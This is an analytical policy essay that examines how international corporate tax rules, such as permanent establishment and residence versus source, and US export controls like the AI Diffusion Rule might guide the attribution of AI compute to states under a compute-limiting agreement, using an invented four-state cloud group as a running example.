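# International tax rules for multinational digital business as a precedent for attributing AI compute to states

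## The attribution problem and how tax law divides a multinational

The chips in an AI data centre can be located in one state and owned by a company in a second. That company may have its parent in a third state, its customer in a fourth and the customer's end users in a fifth. An international agreement that limits or shares computing power for AI would have to choose among these states, because a limit on each state means little until the parties agree which chips count toward which state. *Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips, measured either as a stock (number of chips) or as a flow (chip-hours). *Compute attribution* is deciding which state a given amount of compute counts toward.

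Tax authorities have faced a similar question for a century, because a multinational group earns its profit from activities in many states and each would like to tax some of it. Governments now divide that profit using national statutes, thousands of bilateral treaties and extensive guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Governments have been trying to fix these rules for the past thirteen years.

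A planned cluster in Malaysia shows how the chips, their owner and their user can be tied to different states. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there for research outside China and for customers around the world. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, would own and operate the cluster. Its holding company, according to The Decoder, is in the Cayman Islands, and its founding investors include a venture-capital firm in Singapore. Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was running about $100 million worth at the time. Tom's Hardware noted in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that it was not clear who was paying.

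Such splits are common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and records the operators' nationality. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for compute. Among projects with reported AI uses, the share by value was 56%. These figures are rough because the data stop in 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects. Whatever the exact shares, international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals abroad, including companies. The *host state*, where the chips are located, and the operator's home state can therefore both have a sound claim to jurisdiction over the same data centre.

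Counting chips by user gives a different result again. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers. Epoch AI cautions about its own ownership figures that some data centres belong jointly to a technology company, a developer and outside investors, so the owner is not always clear.

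### The example group

The example group is an invented cloud company with 100,000 AI chips, yearly revenue of €40 billion and yearly profit of €12 billion. Its parent company is in State A. A subsidiary in State B, where taxes are low, legally owns all the chips, but none of them are there. 40,000 are in State A and 60,000 are in State C, where a local affiliate operates the data centre. In State D, the group has only customers.

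| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group company | Parent | Subsidiary that owns the chips | Affiliate that operates the data centre | None |
| Chips standing there | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Chips owned by a company there | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff and payroll | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Sales and chip-hours used | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Revenue from customers there | €12 billion | €0 | €8 billion | €20 billion |

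Suppose each state applies whichever test gives it the most compute. A counts all 100,000 chips because its parent company controls them. B counts by legal title and also gets 100,000. C counts the 60,000 chips on its soil. D counts by use and gets 50,000, since it accounts for half the chip-hours. Together the four states report 310,000 chips, more than three times the actual fleet.

Now suppose a treaty caps each state's compute, so each government prefers a low count. A and C count by legal title, which lies in B. B and D count by location, and the chips are in neither state, so the total is zero. Each test is reasonable on its own, and a treaty that let the parties choose between them would permit both results.

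Tax lawyers call the two failures double taxation and double non-taxation. The best-known case of double non-taxation is Apple, which incorporated subsidiaries in Ireland and managed them from the United States. Irish law at the time based a company's residence on where it was managed, while American law based it on where it was incorporated. Neither government misapplied its own law, but the subsidiaries were resident nowhere for tax purposes.

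### Residence and source

Double taxation was the older worry. In *Prevention of International Double Taxation and Fiscal Evasion*, a history of the League of Nations' work on the problem, Carroll (1939) recalled that a firm trading abroad after the First World War could owe more than half its income in combined taxes, and in some cases more than all of it. In 1921 the League asked four economists for a theory. The legal scholar Mehrotra traces the later development of the international tax regime to their report.

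Bruins, Einaudi and colleagues (1923), in *Report on double taxation submitted to the Financial Committee*, started from the ideal that a person should pay tax once, according to ability to pay, and that the states concerned should divide the liability according to the person's *economic allegiance* to each. They judged allegiance by where the wealth is produced, where the finished result is found, where the owner can enforce rights to it, and where the owner lives and spends it. They gave most weight to production and the owner's home, which survive in the field's central distinction between the *source state*, where income arises, and the *residence state*, where the taxpayer has its tax home.

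Bruins and colleagues give an example that resembles the case of a data centre. A manager runs an estate in Java, directors in Amsterdam control the company, and a shareholder in London receives part of the profit. They found it hard to say whether production ended in Java or whether the directors in Amsterdam were an essential part of it.

The economists hesitated less about physical equipment. They put factory machinery in the same class as land, because it had no economic value apart from the site where it worked, and they gave the owner's domicile little weight. On that reasoning, the example group's 60,000 chips in C would count mostly toward C, whoever held title. But the reasoning only partly fits chips. A chip is useless without a building, power and cooling, but its owner can move it to another country. The economists also conceded that the owner of a factory, unlike the owner of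 a field, could have chosen to build somewhere else.

Income proved much harder to divide than things. A single profit may depend on growing, shipping, managing and selling in four different countries, and Bruins and colleagues wrote that allocating it among those countries seemed "almost to baffle analysis". According to Carroll's summary, they finally recommended that source states with developed income taxes exempt non-residents, which would have left the residence state to tax the income.

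Tax officials would not go so far. Many governments, especially those of developing countries, relied on taxing foreign business at source, and the officials whom the League convened next worked out a compromise that divided taxing rights by type of income. In 1928 government experts from twenty-seven countries adopted three model treaties based on this compromise. Under the rule for business profits that treaties still follow, a state may tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there, meaning a fixed place of business or a dependent agent, and then only the profits earned through it. Only the residence state may tax all other business profits. It may also tax its companies' worldwide income, but where the source state has taxed first, it must either exempt the income or credit the foreign tax.

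The League did not secure a general tax treaty. Italy and the successor states of Austria-Hungary signed a convention in Rome in 1922, but it took effect only between Italy and Austria. In the 1930s the League's Fiscal Committee drafted a multilateral convention on business profits, but too few governments supported it to justify a conference, so the committee recirculated the text as a basis for bilateral treaties. Governments have normally used bilateral treaties ever since. They negotiate them from two templates, the OECD Model and the United Nations Model, and the UN version leaves somewhat more taxing rights to the source state.

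### One company at a time

A corporate group is economically one business, but the treaties and most national laws tax each company in it separately. In the 1920s, tax collectors had tried to tax a foreign parent's profits by treating its local subsidiary as a mere "organ" of the parent, and a League draft of 1927 listed affiliated companies as a form of permanent establishment. The 1928 meeting removed them from the list because it considered them independent legal entities.

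The Fiscal Committee later rejected dividing an enterprise's whole income among states in proportion to the business or assets in each, except as a last resort. The objection was partly practical. According to Carroll, under whole-enterprise taxation each administration demanded the head office's worldwide accounts, translated and adapted to its own law, and tended to find that the largest part of the profit had arisen in its own country.

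Separate taxation, though, depends on the prices that companies in a group charge each other. When the subsidiary in B supplies chips to the affiliate in C, the charge is income in B and a cost in C. The group controls both companies and would like to set the charge at whatever level makes its total tax bill lowest. To prevent this, the *arm's length principle* requires companies in one group to price their dealings with each other as independent companies would, and a tax authority may correct the accounts if they do not. The principle works tolerably where independent firms make comparable deals. Where there are no such deals, the authority and the company can each defend a range of prices, and the choice within the range is close to arbitrary. In the example group, every €1 billion that the subsidiary in B adds to its yearly charges moves €1 billion of taxable profit from A or C to B without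 moving any chips.

### What digital business broke

The 1920s compromise suited firms that needed a factory, a shop or a warehouse to do much business in a country. A company that sells over a network needs none of these. Facebook has some 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, and no office there, according to Human Rights Watch. Bangladesh is a *market state*, one that has a company's customers or users but usually little else of its business. The example group earns half its revenue, €20 billion, from customers in D. Under an ordinary treaty, D may not tax any of the €12 billion profit because the group has no place of business or agent there. D lacks *nexus*, the connection a state must show with a business before taxing it.

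The other weakness was that intangible assets are easy to move. A group can assign a patent, a brand or a piece of software by contract to a company in a low-tax state, and its affiliates elsewhere then pay that company licence fees. Such assets are often unique, so tax authorities often have no market price to compare with the fee. The location of chips does not raise this problem, because they are physical objects that draw a great deal of electricity. But legal title to chips passes by contract, as it does for a patent, which is how the subsidiary in B comes to own 100,000 chips located elsewhere.

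### From BEPS to the United Nations talks

Most governments put up with corporate tax avoidance until the financial crisis of 2008 left them short of revenue. In 2012 committees of the United States Senate and the British House of Commons questioned executives in public; one from Starbucks told the British committee that the company had been unprofitable in the United Kingdom in fourteen of its fifteen years there. The G20 group of large economies asked the OECD to act. The OECD's project on *base erosion and profit shifting* (BEPS) began in 2013 with fifteen lines of work and delivered its reports in 2015. It mostly tightened the existing system, adding rules against treaty abuse and requiring large groups to report profits, sales and staff country by country. Governments still disagreed about how much of a digital group's profit the market state should be able to tax.

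That dispute passed to the Inclusive Framework, a wider body that the OECD set up to continue the work and that now has about 147 member jurisdictions. In 2021 more than 135 of them agreed on a two-part package. Pillar One would reallocate some of the largest groups' profits to market states through a rule called Amount A. Pillar Two is a minimum tax of 15%. Many governments have since enacted the minimum tax, but Pillar One has stalled. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) links the move to bring the subject to the United Nations with this slow progress and with developing countries' complaint that the OECD sidelined their interests.

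Nigeria opened that route in December 2022 with a General Assembly resolution on behalf of the African Group. Terms of reference for a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation followed, with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against them. The American delegation has since walked out of the talks. The negotiating committee has nine sessions between 2025 and 2027 to write the convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on disputes. According to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), negotiators seek consensus on the protocols but may decide by majority, which worried some European delegates. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs to 10 December. The Center for Economic and Social Rights judges in *The UN Tax Convention heads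 to Nairobi* that the revised draft convention before delegates leaves several of the most important questions unresolved. Three more sessions are due in 2027, and the final texts should reach the General Assembly that September.

The main dispute is again about which connection counts. A draft article that delegates discussed in November 2025 named three grounds for a right to tax: value creation, market location and revenue generation. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025), Estonia suggested reading them as a ranking, and Kenya denied that there was one. The chair noted that any one of the three would be relevant and that they need not all be present. The African Group wanted to replace "and" with "or" so that nobody could read the text as requiring all three. That change could decide whether State D has a claim, because a state with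 customers but no chips or staff would struggle to show that value creation took place there. If the text used "or", A and C would have claims as well as D, and the article provides no way to size one claim against another. IISD reports that delegates still disagreed in August 2026 over the proper mix of supply-side and demand-side connections.

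## How compute has been counted against states so far

No treaty yet assigns compute to states. The nearest thing to an attribution rule was a US export regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued it a week before President Biden left office and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's caps therefore never bound anyone, and nobody learned how companies would have avoided them. The text is still useful because BIS had to decide which chips counted toward a country and which toward a company.

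### Country accounts and company accounts

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, and it covered chips made abroad with American technology. BIS sorted destinations into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and eighteen allies, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, whose companies could generally buy without a licence. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, and the country caps applied to them.

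Each middle-tier country received an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) put the allocation at around 50,000 advanced chips, which implies about 15,800 units per chip, close to the rating of an Nvidia H100. India and Malta received the same allocation, although BIS could double it for a country whose government gave security assurances.

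BIS planned to track each allocation by adding up the TPP on the licences it granted for that destination, and to refuse further licences once the total reached the limit. The allocation applied to the installed base, so chips that broke down or left the country were supposed to be subtracted. But a tally of licences counts only arrivals, so it would have overstated the installed base unless someone also reported those removals.

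A company could get out of its host country's allocation by becoming a *validated end user*, a buyer that BIS had vetted for security. Companies headquartered in the top tier could get universal status, which let them build in most of the world within limits by location. A holder could put at most a quarter of its AI computing power outside the top tier and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country, and a US holder had to keep at least half in the United States. National status, which was also open to middle-tier companies, gave each holder a separate allowance in a given country. That allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 chips) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 chips) in 2027. BIS meant these ceilings to stay about twelve months behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need.

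BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* illustrates the division with a company called ABC. While ABC has no special status, every chip it receives under licence counts toward the host country's allocation. Once ABC gains national status, it has its own allocation, and its chips no longer count toward the country's.

No chip counted against both a country's allowance and a company's, but the country total did not measure how much compute a country had. It left out chips installed before January 2025 and shipments that needed no licence, such as orders of up to about 1,700 chips per buyer per year. Several validated companies could also operate in one country, each with its own allowance, so a country that had used up its 50,000 chips could lawfully have hosted several hundred thousand more.

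### The owner and its ultimate parent

Tax treaties treat each company in a group separately, but for its percentage limits, BIS counted a company's chips together with those of its subsidiaries and parents. A company in a top-tier country also lost its exemption from licensing if its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the top tier.

Since October 2023 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, wherever the company operates, because Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this requirement stayed in force while the caps went unenforced, because it predates them.

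BIS recognised that different parties may own, guard, run and use the chips. It made the owner apply for validated status and required a separate authorisation for the operator if that was a different party. The rule restricted renting out enough capacity to train the most powerful models, but customers anywhere could still use models over the internet, and none of the compute they used counted toward their own state.

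Counting by ownership would have assigned rented chips to their owners. Most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, for example, would have counted in their cloud providers' fleets. A company near its limit might also have sold some chips to an independent firm and rented them back. Those chips would no longer have counted toward the seller's limit, but the system would still have covered them, because the buyer would have needed either a share of the host country's allocation or validated status of its own.

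### The example group under the rule

Suppose State A is the United States and States B, C and D are in the middle tier. The 40,000 chips in A face no cap. No chips count toward B, although a company there holds title to the whole fleet, because BIS licensed chips by destination and considered the subsidiary's parent rather than the subsidiary itself. None count toward D either, although customers there use half the chip-hours. The 60,000 chips in C total about 950 million TPP, and their treatment depends on the group's status.

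| Route | Chips in C count toward | Ceiling in C | Result for 60,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | State C | About 50,000, shared with all other licensed buyers | 10,000 over |
| Universal status | The group | 7% of the group's fleet, or 7,000 | 53,000 over |
| National status | The group's own allowance in C | About 60,000 by mid-2025, 320,000 in 2027 | Within the ceiling |

Even the ordinary licence is less clear than the table suggests. BIS would have presumed approval for end users headquartered in the top tier and limited other end users to the country allocation. The affiliate is headquartered in C, but its parent is in A. Whether BIS approved the last 10,000 chips might have depended on which company the application named.

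The percentage limits favour large fleets. Under universal status, the group could keep 60,000 chips in C only if it owned about 857,000 in total. It could reach that total by adding chips in the United States, which would make the cluster in C lawful with no change in C itself. This suited BIS, which wanted most computing power to remain in the United States and allied countries. An agreement that capped the compute in each state could not work this way, because C's count would depend on what the group built elsewhere.

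### From the chip's owner to its customer

The AI Diffusion Rule remained law for eighteen months after enforcement stopped. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rescission removed both the country allocations and the company caps, according to Gayed's investment newsletter piece, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

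The replacement rule is based on who uses the chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100-class chips) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote access in third countries. A non-Chinese company would own the 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia, but ByteDance's use would be far above the threshold. The rule does, however, have an exception for commercial recommender systems.

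Morrison Foerster point out that the threshold also applies across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. Without that provision, an operator could have split a large customer's work among several small sites. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempted buyers with an American parent, so the requirement there now depends on both the location and the parent company's nationality.

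In under two years, American rules have tied chips to a state through their location, their owner's parent company and their customer's parent company. These connections can overlap with little harm in export control, because a shipment that needs a licence for two reasons is still one shipment. But when compute is counted by state, a chip connected to two states appears in both national totals.

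### Territory or nationality

The study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States gives an idea of how large the overlap could be. In mid-2024, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries. They followed up with manual searches and checked the underlying sources themselves. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

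Richardson and colleagues combined the American operators' 48% share of investment value with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. If American operators run 48% of the remaining 46%, the United States has a claim to 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of world capacity.

A government that wants to know how far its authority might extend can reasonably add its claims based on territory and nationality. But this method counts some compute twice, because the 22% of the world's compute that American companies operate abroad is also on other states' territory. If every state counted by territory and the United States also counted by nationality, the national totals would add up to at least 122% of the world's compute.

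The choice between the two tests would change which state much of the compute is counted against. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment value that the researchers could tie to either an American or a Chinese operator, and in another eight, Chinese companies did. A count by territory would count data centres run by foreign companies against those host countries, while a count by the operator's nationality would count most of that compute against the United States.

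The nationality figures are also much less certain. The researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment value. American operators accounted for about three quarters of the rest. If that proportion also held for the unidentified part, the American claim would be nearly 90% of world capacity instead of 76%. Missing data on Chinese projects could lower the figure. A count by territory avoids this problem, because inspectors can find a building without knowing who operates it.

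Neither hosting a data centre nor being its operator's home state guarantees control over it. Richardson and colleagues note that a government's claim over a data centre matters only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and existing agreements allow it. The host can send inspectors or cut off the electricity, while the operator's home state can give orders to the company's management. A treaty that attributed compute to one of these states might still need the other to enforce the limit.

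### What verification takes for granted

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have to assume an answer to the question of which state compute counts against. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. Richardson and colleagues build on this idea and suggest that data centre operators could keep records, check AI companies' commitments about compute and enforce regulations. Under this approach, the operator's nationality gives a government leverage over chips abroad.

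Most maps of the world's compute instead count it by territory. Richardson and colleagues discuss three studies of national capacity, all of which rely on location, although one notes that ownership and jurisdiction can diverge. An agreement might easily take its starting figures from such a map and its later figures from operators' reports. The example group's 60,000 chips would then be counted towards C at first and might later be counted towards A, because the operator's parent is there.

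Better monitoring would not remove the difficulty. An inspector could confirm that 60,000 chips are in C, and perhaps what they are computing, but which state they should count toward depends on a legal rule that the parties must settle beforehand.

### The reversed incentive

Governments compete to tax profit, and a company taxed twice on the same profit has good reason to complain. A cap on compute reverses the incentive, because each state would like to host data centres but have them counted against another state. If a chip goes uncounted, only the other parties to the agreement lose. The company, its host state and its home state all gain room under their limits, so none of them has a reason to report it.

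Under the Diffusion Rule, chips on a validated company's account did not count against the host country's allocation, so a middle-tier government had reason to help its companies qualify. Winter-Levy describes the separate accounting as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American standards. BIS could offer this incentive because it controlled both the company and country allocations. Under a treaty, governments might seek the same exemption with no security standards attached.

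States would instead want a high count if an agreement shared out benefits, such as revenue or access to powerful models, in proportion to each state's compute. A single agreement could also give a state reason to want a high count first and a low one later. If it limited each state to 80% of the compute declared in the first year, C could declare the 60,000 chips on its territory and receive a limit of 48,000. The next year, C could count by legal title, assign all 60,000 to B, and have its whole limit free for new chips. To prevent this, the agreement would have to use the same attribution rule for the starting figures and every later count.

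### Five tests for an attribution rule

The cases so far suggest five tests for any rule that a compute agreement might borrow from tax law. The first two are that the rule should count every chip and that it should count no chip twice. A rule can pass both and still divide a chip between states, say half to C and half to D, as long as the shares add up to exactly one. The Diffusion Rule avoided double counting but left many chips out of its country accounts, and it did not need to convert its company accounts into national totals.

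The count should also be *hard to manipulate*, meaning that a change on paper should not alter it. A company can transfer title between subsidiaries with a contract, but to move 60,000 chips it needs another building with enough power and cooling. BIS's parent test would defeat a transfer within the group but would be less effective against a sale to an independent firm that rented the chips back.

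A rule is *checkable* if other parties can confirm the count without trusting the state or company that would gain from a false one. A count by location is the most checkable. Checking a count by ownership requires corporate records from several countries, and checking a count by customer requires the provider's own books, which may show only the company that signed the contract and not its ultimate parent. The November 2026 rule deals with this by applying only where the exporter has knowledge of the customer. That may be enough for a licence requirement, but under a cap it would give providers a reason not to ask who their customers are.

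Finally, the rule must be *acceptable* to the states that have to agree to it. BIS did not need other states' consent. It placed India and almost two dozen NATO members in the middle tier, and Winter-Levy warned that other countries might see the rule as coercion. American chip and cloud companies objected that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, but officials replied that China had few chips to spare. The United States could impose its terms only while buyers lacked a good alternative. States negotiating a treaty would compare how each test changed their own totals. Those with large foreign-run data centres would have good reason to resist counting compute by territory, even though inspectors could check that count most easily.

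## Permanent establishment: when a server ties a foreign company to a state

Under tax treaties, machines in State C allow C to tax a foreign company only if they amount to a permanent establishment under Article 5 of the OECD Model. A permanent establishment is a place where the company itself carries on business.

### The test step by step

Governments and courts interpret Article 5 using the OECD's *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment*. A *place of business* can be premises, machinery, equipment or even a pitch in a market. The company may own it, rent it or even occupy it illegally.

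The place must be *fixed*, meaning it stays at a particular site for some length of time. Equipment does not have to be attached to the ground. There is no minimum period, but the OECD observes that governments have not normally found a permanent establishment where a business stayed for less than six months. The site must also be in a state's territory. No OECD member would agree that a satellite in geostationary orbit meets this requirement, so by the same reasoning chips in that orbit would not be a permanent establishment anywhere.

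The place must be *at the company's disposal*, which is the most troublesome condition. The company doesn't need a legal right to the place, but merely being present there is not enough. For example, a salesman who regularly visits a customer's office does not have that office at his disposal. The OECD does consider a client's building to be at the disposal of a painter who spends three days a week there for two years, though Germany has recorded its disagreement.

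The company must also carry on its business *through* the place. It usually does this through employees, but automatic equipment can be enough if the company runs it for its own account. In the OECD's example, a company that sets up vending machines may have a permanent establishment if it also operates them, but does not if it leases them to somebody else.

Finally, the activity must be more than *preparatory or auxiliary*. Advertising and gathering market data usually do not meet this condition, but an activity that is auxiliary for one company can be the main business of another.

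### Websites, servers and hosting

In March 2000 the OECD circulated a revised draft on how these conditions apply to online business, *The Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition*, and later added guidance on servers to the Commentary. A server can be a place of business because it is equipment with a location, but the website it stores cannot, because it consists of software and data and has no location.

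A company that owns or leases a server and operates it can have a permanent establishment where the server is. A company that puts its website on a hosting provider's server normally does not, even if it chose the server and pays for the disk space it uses. The provider is not normally the company's agent either, because it has no authority to sign contracts in the company's name and hosts many other customers.

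A server in a data centre is fixed if it in fact stays in place, however easily the company could move it. The company needs no staff at the site to have a permanent establishment there if the equipment can run without them. The OECD compares such a server to automatic pumping equipment at an oil or gas field.

Whether a server does more than auxiliary work depends on its owner's business. An online retailer's server is auxiliary if it only displays a catalogue, but not if it concludes the sale, takes payment and delivers the product. For a hosting provider, running servers is an essential part of the business, and the same must be true of a company that sells AI computing. An AI developer that uses chips only to train its own models is a harder case. It could describe training as research, which tax officials have traditionally accepted as a possible auxiliary activity, but it sells the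 trained model.

Several governments do not accept this guidance. The British tax authority, HMRC, holds that a server cannot as such be a permanent establishment of a business selling through a website, whether the business owns the server, rents it or otherwise has it at its disposal. In its latest update to the Model, the OECD (2025) records that Chile and Greece do not accept all of the server guidance, that Mexico and Portugal reserve the right not to follow it, and that Türkiye reserves its position. The same update added a numerical guideline for people who work from home abroad. If they spend less than 50% of their working time there, the home is generally not the employer's place of business. The OECD gives no such figure for servers, and officials still decide each case on its facts.

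### Rulings on automatic equipment

In 1996, before the server guidance existed, the German Federal Fiscal Court found that an unstaffed pipeline was a permanent establishment. A Dutch company used the underground pipeline to move oil products across Germany. It controlled the flow by computer from the Netherlands, had no employees in Germany and left repairs to contractors. The court based its finding on the fact that transport through the pipeline was the company's main business.

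In 2013, a tax tribunal in Kolkata, India, reached the opposite result. Right Florists had bought online advertising from foreign companies in the Google and Yahoo groups. The tribunal held that a search engine visible in India was not a permanent establishment when its servers were outside the country.

The Indian Authority for Advance Rulings went further in 2018 in a case brought by MasterCard's Singapore company. Banks in India kept small MasterCard processors, owned by an Indian affiliate, on their premises. The company argued that the devices did only preliminary work because the main processing took place on servers abroad. The Authority nevertheless found that the processors were at the Singapore company's disposal and formed a permanent establishment. An advance ruling binds only the applicant and the tax authority, but this one shows that a company may have a permanent establishment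 through equipment that others own and house.

The Indian Supreme Court took a similarly broad view of disposal in July 2025. It held that a Hyatt company in Dubai had a permanent establishment in a Delhi hotel it did not own, because a twenty-year contract gave it extensive control over how the hotel was run. The same argument might apply to a foreign cloud company that closely directs a local data centre operator.

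### One site, four contracts

The example group has 60,000 chips in State C. The affiliate that operates the site is a company resident in C, so C can tax its profits without finding a permanent establishment. Whether C can also tax a foreign company depends on the contracts.

| Contract for chips in C | Who runs the chips for its own business | Foreign company with a permanent establishment in C |
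|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary in B leases all 60,000 to the affiliate, which sells computing to the parent | Affiliate in C | None |
| The subsidiary in B keeps control and pays the affiliate to maintain them | Subsidiary in B | Subsidiary in B |
| The parent leases the chips and the space and runs them remotely from A | Parent in A | Parent in A |
| A customer in D leases 5,000 of them and runs them itself | Customer, for those 5,000 | Customer in D |

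Under the first contract, the subsidiary in B only leases out equipment, which the OECD does not consider enough to create a permanent establishment. The parent has no permanent establishment either, because it only buys a service. The subsidiary can also send technicians, as long as they only operate or maintain the chips under the affiliate's direction and control. If the technicians answer to the subsidiary instead, it may be doing more than leasing, and C may have a claim.

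The customer's case is less certain than the table suggests. Ordinary hosting does not put a server at the customer's disposal, but an AI developer may rent a whole cluster for several years, decide what runs on it and exclude everyone else. That arrangement has features of both hosting and a lease. Governments have not settled a similar question about cables and pipelines. Germany reserves its position on whether a company that buys capacity in someone else's line can have that line at its disposal.

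A compute agreement could use this test and count chips toward their host state only if they formed a permanent establishment of a foreign company. C's count would then be 60,000 under the second and third contracts and zero under the first. The drafters could remove that difference by also counting chips operated by resident companies, but C's total would still depend on the terms of private leases, even though all four contracts leave the same chips in the same building.

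The parts of the test that deal with place would carry over much better. For example, the OECD's rule that only actual movement matters would stop an operator from claiming that its chips are mobile just because they could be moved. Requiring that the equipment be at the company's disposal would add nothing to a count by location and would make the count easier to manipulate. The six-month practice would also let an operator keep chips out of every state's count by moving them twice a year. Counting the chips at each site on a given date would avoid this.

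### Agents and fragmented businesses

Companies had long arranged their affairs to stay just below the threshold, and one of the BEPS project's fifteen actions addressed this. The OECD's *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* (2015) proposed changes to Article 5, and the OECD added them to its Model Tax Convention in 2017.

One target was the *commissionnaire* arrangement, in which a local company sells a foreign company's goods in its own name. The old rule on dependent agents covered only people who habitually concluded contracts in the foreign company's name, so the local company could do all the selling without creating a permanent establishment. The new rule also covers an agent who habitually plays the principal role leading to contracts that the foreign company routinely approves without material changes. If the example group opened a sales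 office in D whose staff persuaded customers to accept the parent's standard terms, D would have a much stronger claim under the new rule. The new rule does not strengthen D's claim if the group has no staff or agent there.

Action 7 also targeted fragmentation, where a group could give storage to one affiliate and delivery to another, and each could claim that its own activity was auxiliary. Under the new rule, neither can use the exception if the activities are complementary parts of one cohesive business and together amount to more than auxiliary work. The November 2026 export rule treats "linked" data centres in a similar way. Action 7 still does not merge the affiliates into one taxpayer, so tax authorities must assess each company separately.

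The BEPS Monitoring Group's *Reform of the Criteria for Taxable Presence (Permanent Establishment)* welcomed the move away from treating affiliates as independent but called the proposals too limited. The proposals covered sales only where an affiliate or agent was involved in concluding contracts, and a company that sells entirely online may need neither.

The changes also apply unevenly. In draft commentary for its own Model, the United Nations (2023) describes them as "prospective only", so they do not affect how governments should read older treaties. The OECD's multilateral convention for amending existing treaties let governments decline the new permanent establishment rules, and many did. The United States never signed the convention. Two foreign companies with identical operations in C may face different tests because their home states have different treaties with C. A compute agreement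 with many parties would need a single definition that applies to all of them.

### A permanent establishment with little profit

Even when a host state proves that a data centre is a permanent establishment, it may tax only the profits attributable to the data centre. Under the OECD's *Commentary on Article 7 Concerning the Taxation of Business Profits*, officials treat the establishment as a separate and independent company and estimate what such a company would have earned from the same activities.

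Officials begin by identifying what the establishment does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. They assign risks and the economic ownership of assets according to *significant people functions*, rather than simply by the location of the equipment. These functions are the work of the staff whose decisions matter most in acquiring assets or taking on risks. Officials then price the establishment's dealings with the rest of the company as if the two were unrelated.

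Under the contract in which the parent runs the chips remotely from A, the staff who choose the chips, set prices and find customers are all in A. The site in C provides space, electricity and routine maintenance, for which an independent contractor might earn its costs plus a modest margin. If those costs were €1.5 billion a year and the margin 10%, C could tax €150 million of profit. This is about 1% of the group's €12 billion profit, although the site holds 60% of the group's chips.

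The OECD accepts that an establishment may have no attributable profit even if the company as a whole is profitable, and that it may have attributable profit even if the company as a whole is not. Action 7 had created more permanent establishments without settling how much profit to attribute to each, and the OECD later published *Additional Guidance on the Attribution of Profits to Permanent Establishments* (2018), with worked examples on commissionnaires, online advertising sales and procurement.

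India and Nigeria reject the OECD's current approach to attribution, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and others reserve the right to use the older version of Article 7. India also reserves the right to tax some profits that did not pass through the establishment, such as those from sales in India of the same kind of goods that the establishment sells.

A compute agreement that counted chips by location would not need this second stage, because the number of chips at a site does not depend on where the people who direct them work.

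### India gives up a claim

Foreign cloud companies in India faced the risk that tax officials would use a local data centre to claim profits earned around the world. A presentation by ICAI Pune, a branch of the Indian accountants' institute, describes a pattern in which an Indian company sets up a data centre, a foreign company buys its services, and officials allege that the foreign company's income from customers outside India belongs to the data centre. Indian officials had also pursued Amazon Web Services in court, but that litigation was mainly about whether customers' fees were royalties or technical service fees.

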